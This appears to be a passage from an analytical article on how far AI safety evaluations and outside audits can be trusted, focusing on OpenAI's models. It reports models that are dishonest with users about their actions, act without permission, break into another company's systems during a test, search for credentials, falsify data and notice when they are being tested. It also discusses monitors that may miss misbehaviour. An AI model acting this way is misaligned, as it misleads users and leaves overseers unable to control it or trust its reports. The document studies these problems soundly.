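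OpenAI owned the conversations, the grading model and the model under test, and its staff did the study, so by IEEE's definitions the check had no managerial or financial independence. Still, the comparison with real use could have counted against the method, and in part it did. The team published the failed prediction about past rates and the error by a factor of 21. After seeing the outcomes, it also found and corrected two mistakes in its analysis that had favoured the simulation. The team had publicly registered its forecasts before the outcomes were known, which made it much harder to adjust them to fit.

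The grading model is a weaker point, because the forecast and the measured outcome both relied on the same grader. Close agreement shows that the two measurements are consistent, but both could be wrong. If a model lies in 400 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of the lies, the forecast and the later measurement could both be 200 per 100,000, and the forecast would look perfect. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier work, but to check them, an outsider would need to compare a sample of their decisions with human judgements.

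The conversations would also not be an independent test if the candidate model was trained on them. An outsider should check that it was not, because the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

People outside the company can do a rougher version of the study. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, the team also correctly identified which of two models would behave better in about 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. That is precise enough to spot large differences, but not to check most limits.

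### A model that failed

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a check with consequences. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

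The model was therefore better by some measures but still unfit for release. OpenAI also seems to have raised its standards beforehand. Earlier in 2026, its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds", among other measures.

Because OpenAI gave up a product over these tests, passing them is stronger evidence than passing tests that no model ever fails. But one rejection does not show how many unsafe models would pass. The tests caught a model whose dishonesty was visible, and a model that hid it better might have passed. Withholding a model from the public also does not make it safe for the company's own staff to use. According to Ray, Jain told reporters that development has to be safe inside the company as well.

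### Does "better aligned" mean aligned?

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release, as "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol". Part of the evidence comes from the 54,218 replayed programming tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour (level 3 or above) in 73 of Sol's tasks and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Minor misbehaviour fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

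Critics accept that Astra causes fewer problems in everyday work but object to calling this alignment. Training against misbehaviour may have taught Astra only which violations get caught, which would also reduce how often it is flagged in ordinary tasks. The problem would appear only when the model had a strong reason to break a rule and expected to get away with it. Such situations are rare in everyday work and hard to simulate.

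The count also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's. But detection would have had to drop a lot to explain the whole improvement. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have had to catch only 37% of Astra's for each model to have misbehaved in about 91 tasks. Monitors that see only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, and OpenAI's tests suggest that actions alone often reveal the most destructive behaviour.

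OpenAI is fairly careful in places, describing the replayed tasks as an additional sign of risk within the company, not a direct measure of safety for the public. The evidence supports the claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in tasks like these, but it does not establish how Astra would behave with more power or less supervision. A fall in the number of flags, however large, could not establish that by itself.

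### Who checks from outside

Besides its hacking exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances of this. The institute warns that it tested a narrow range of behaviour in simulated settings.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The large improvement over Sol on this outside test was therefore weak evidence of alignment too.

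In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Without those details, the public can't judge how much a completed government test shows.

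Private audits are only beginning. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

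How much these audits can establish will depend on what the auditors are able to examine. To check a claim about a model's behaviour, they would need:

- The version that the developer will release, and notice of any later change to it.
- Recent conversations from real use. Auditors could protect users' privacy by running their tests on the developer's computers and taking away only the totals.
- The model's written reasoning, and that of its predecessor. Apollo could not see Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.
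- Records of training, to find out whether the developer had trained the model on the tests or on close copies of them.
- Enough time to design new tests, and the right to publish unfavourable results.

An audit of procedures requires much less access. The auditor checks that the company has a safety team, follows its own rules and keeps proper records. This can expose a company that skips its tests, but not one whose tests measure the wrong thing. For example, such an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI ran its release tests on its April 2025 GPT-4o update, even though none of those tests measured sycophancy.

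Annual audits are also too infrequent to replace tests of each model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to launch its successor the following month. An audit of the release process could cover both models, but it would not have revealed that the successor was less honest than Astra.
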